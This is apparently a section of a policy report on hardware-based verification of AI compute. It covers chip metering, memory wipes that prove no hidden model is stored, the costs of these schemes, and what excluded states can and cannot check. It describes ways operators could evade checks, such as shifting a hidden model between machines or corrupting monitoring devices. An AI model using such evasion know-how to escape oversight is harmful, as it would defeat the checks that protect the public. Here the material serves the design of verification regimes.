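The best-known proposal for new hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations and stop the chip at an agreed limit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that this design is easier to protect than thousands of small locks spread across a chip, but that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

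Ansari found no working prototype of a system that reliably meters computing on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if chip makers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the system would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. The main hope for an earlier regime is therefore equipment that operators can add to the chips they already have.

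### What engineers had tested by 2026

In a letter published on 28 July 2026, staff from the major AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune (2026)). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots already under way. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes samples of the rack's work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 chips where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. An excluded state should want this kind of testing for any device that members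 ask it to rely on.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* gives the most detailed measurements. A memory wipe is a way to show that a computer doesn't contain a secret model. The inspector sends a short random code, and the computer has to fill its whole memory with numbers calculated from it. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. That is enough time to look a number up but not to recalculate it, so a computer that answers correctly must have overwritten whatever was in its memory before.

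Amodo estimates from tests on H200 hardware that a wipe would take 43 minutes for one tray of newer GB200 chips. Wiping a GB200 system's disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the firm's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 when filled completely. A monthly wipe would take up 0.1% of the machine's time without disks and over 3% with them. The operator would also have to wipe everything at once, because otherwise it could move the hidden model from one machine to the next.

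Nobody knows what a complete system would cost. Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept one only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of the gateway they designed to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Guarding a large data centre around the clock would probably cost far more.

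### What an excluded state cannot check

Most of these designs assume two rivals of similar strength, such as the United States and China. Each can build its own monitoring chips, hire experts to look for tampering, and use spies and satellites to search for hidden sites. A state like Barbados can do very little of this.

The chips are the first obstacle. Cankaya would have each side treat any chip it did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspecting it. By that standard, a state without a chip industry could not trust any chip. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, likewise find that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture.

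An excluded state could do better by buying one hashing device from an American company and another from a Chinese one, connecting both to the same cable, and comparing the results. The same data always has the same correct hash, so a member would have to corrupt both devices in the same way to go unnoticed. This works for simple devices such as network taps, but not for the much more complicated computers that repeat training runs.

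A small state could hire experts, but they might not be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya argues that a state won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If cheating is worth $10 billion to a member and checks would catch it 95% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed about $10.5 billion. China could impose a penalty that large on the United States, but Barbados could not. An excluded state therefore needs evidence that will convince stronger states, so a proof that anyone can check is worth more to it than a green light that only its own inspectors saw.

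No proof about a declared site can rule out an undeclared one. Luvania's inspectors could follow one of Torland's ten bombs without learning whether there was an eleventh. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design. Cankaya calls the solutions to this problem "more politics-shaped" than technical in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the system overview. Satellites and chip sales records would help but could still miss a fairly large site.

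### What a yes or no gives away

Members also have a reason to limit these proofs, because even one-word answers reveal information. The first confirmed "yes" proves that the capability exists, and answers that are harmless individually can reveal more when combined. If outsiders may ask whether a score is above any number they choose, they can find a score between 0 and 100 to the nearest point with seven questions, since each answer halves the range. Torland's team had the same problem and suggested that hosts agree to requests only in principle until they have seen all of them together.

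Refusing to answer can be just as revealing. If a member proves every month that its best model is below a threshold and then skips a month, outsiders will guess why. The regime could fix the questions and thresholds in advance and let members report a crossing confidentially to an intermediary, which would decide when to announce it. That would protect the secret for a while, but outsiders would again have to trust somebody's judgement, in this case the intermediary's.

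### Joint design and a trusted third state

Joint design would solve more of the excluded states' problems than better technology alone. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a verification regime would need to involve states without nuclear weapons to win wide trust, and the British found that the Norwegians challenged some of their long-standing opinions. Much of the work required no secrets, because the teams could develop the box and the procedures with cobalt and a made-up bomb. Engineers from excluded states could likewise use small public models to help design network taps and sealed computers, then publish the designs for anyone to criticise.

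They could also copy the method the Norwegian inspectors used with the seals. Members would supply a batch of monitoring devices, and excluded states would choose some at random, take them home and destroy them while looking for hidden circuits. This suits chips well, because Harack and colleagues report that the techniques that might reveal the full structure of a finished advanced chip would destroy it. Several states could share one laboratory for these inspections.

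A trusted third state could host the neutral data centre and lend its specialists to governments that have none. Harack and colleagues expect the location to matter politically, partly because parties will worry about what happens to the equipment if one of them leaves the agreement. Excluded states would still want their own device on the cable and guards at the door, so that the host could not fake a result alone.

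Neither arrangement would reveal a data centre that a member had kept secret. A third state with strong intelligence services could look for one, but most such states are likely to be inside the regime. Excluded states could instead ask for the right to present evidence of a suspected site, such as a satellite image of an unexplained cooling plant, and to have inspectors visit within days.
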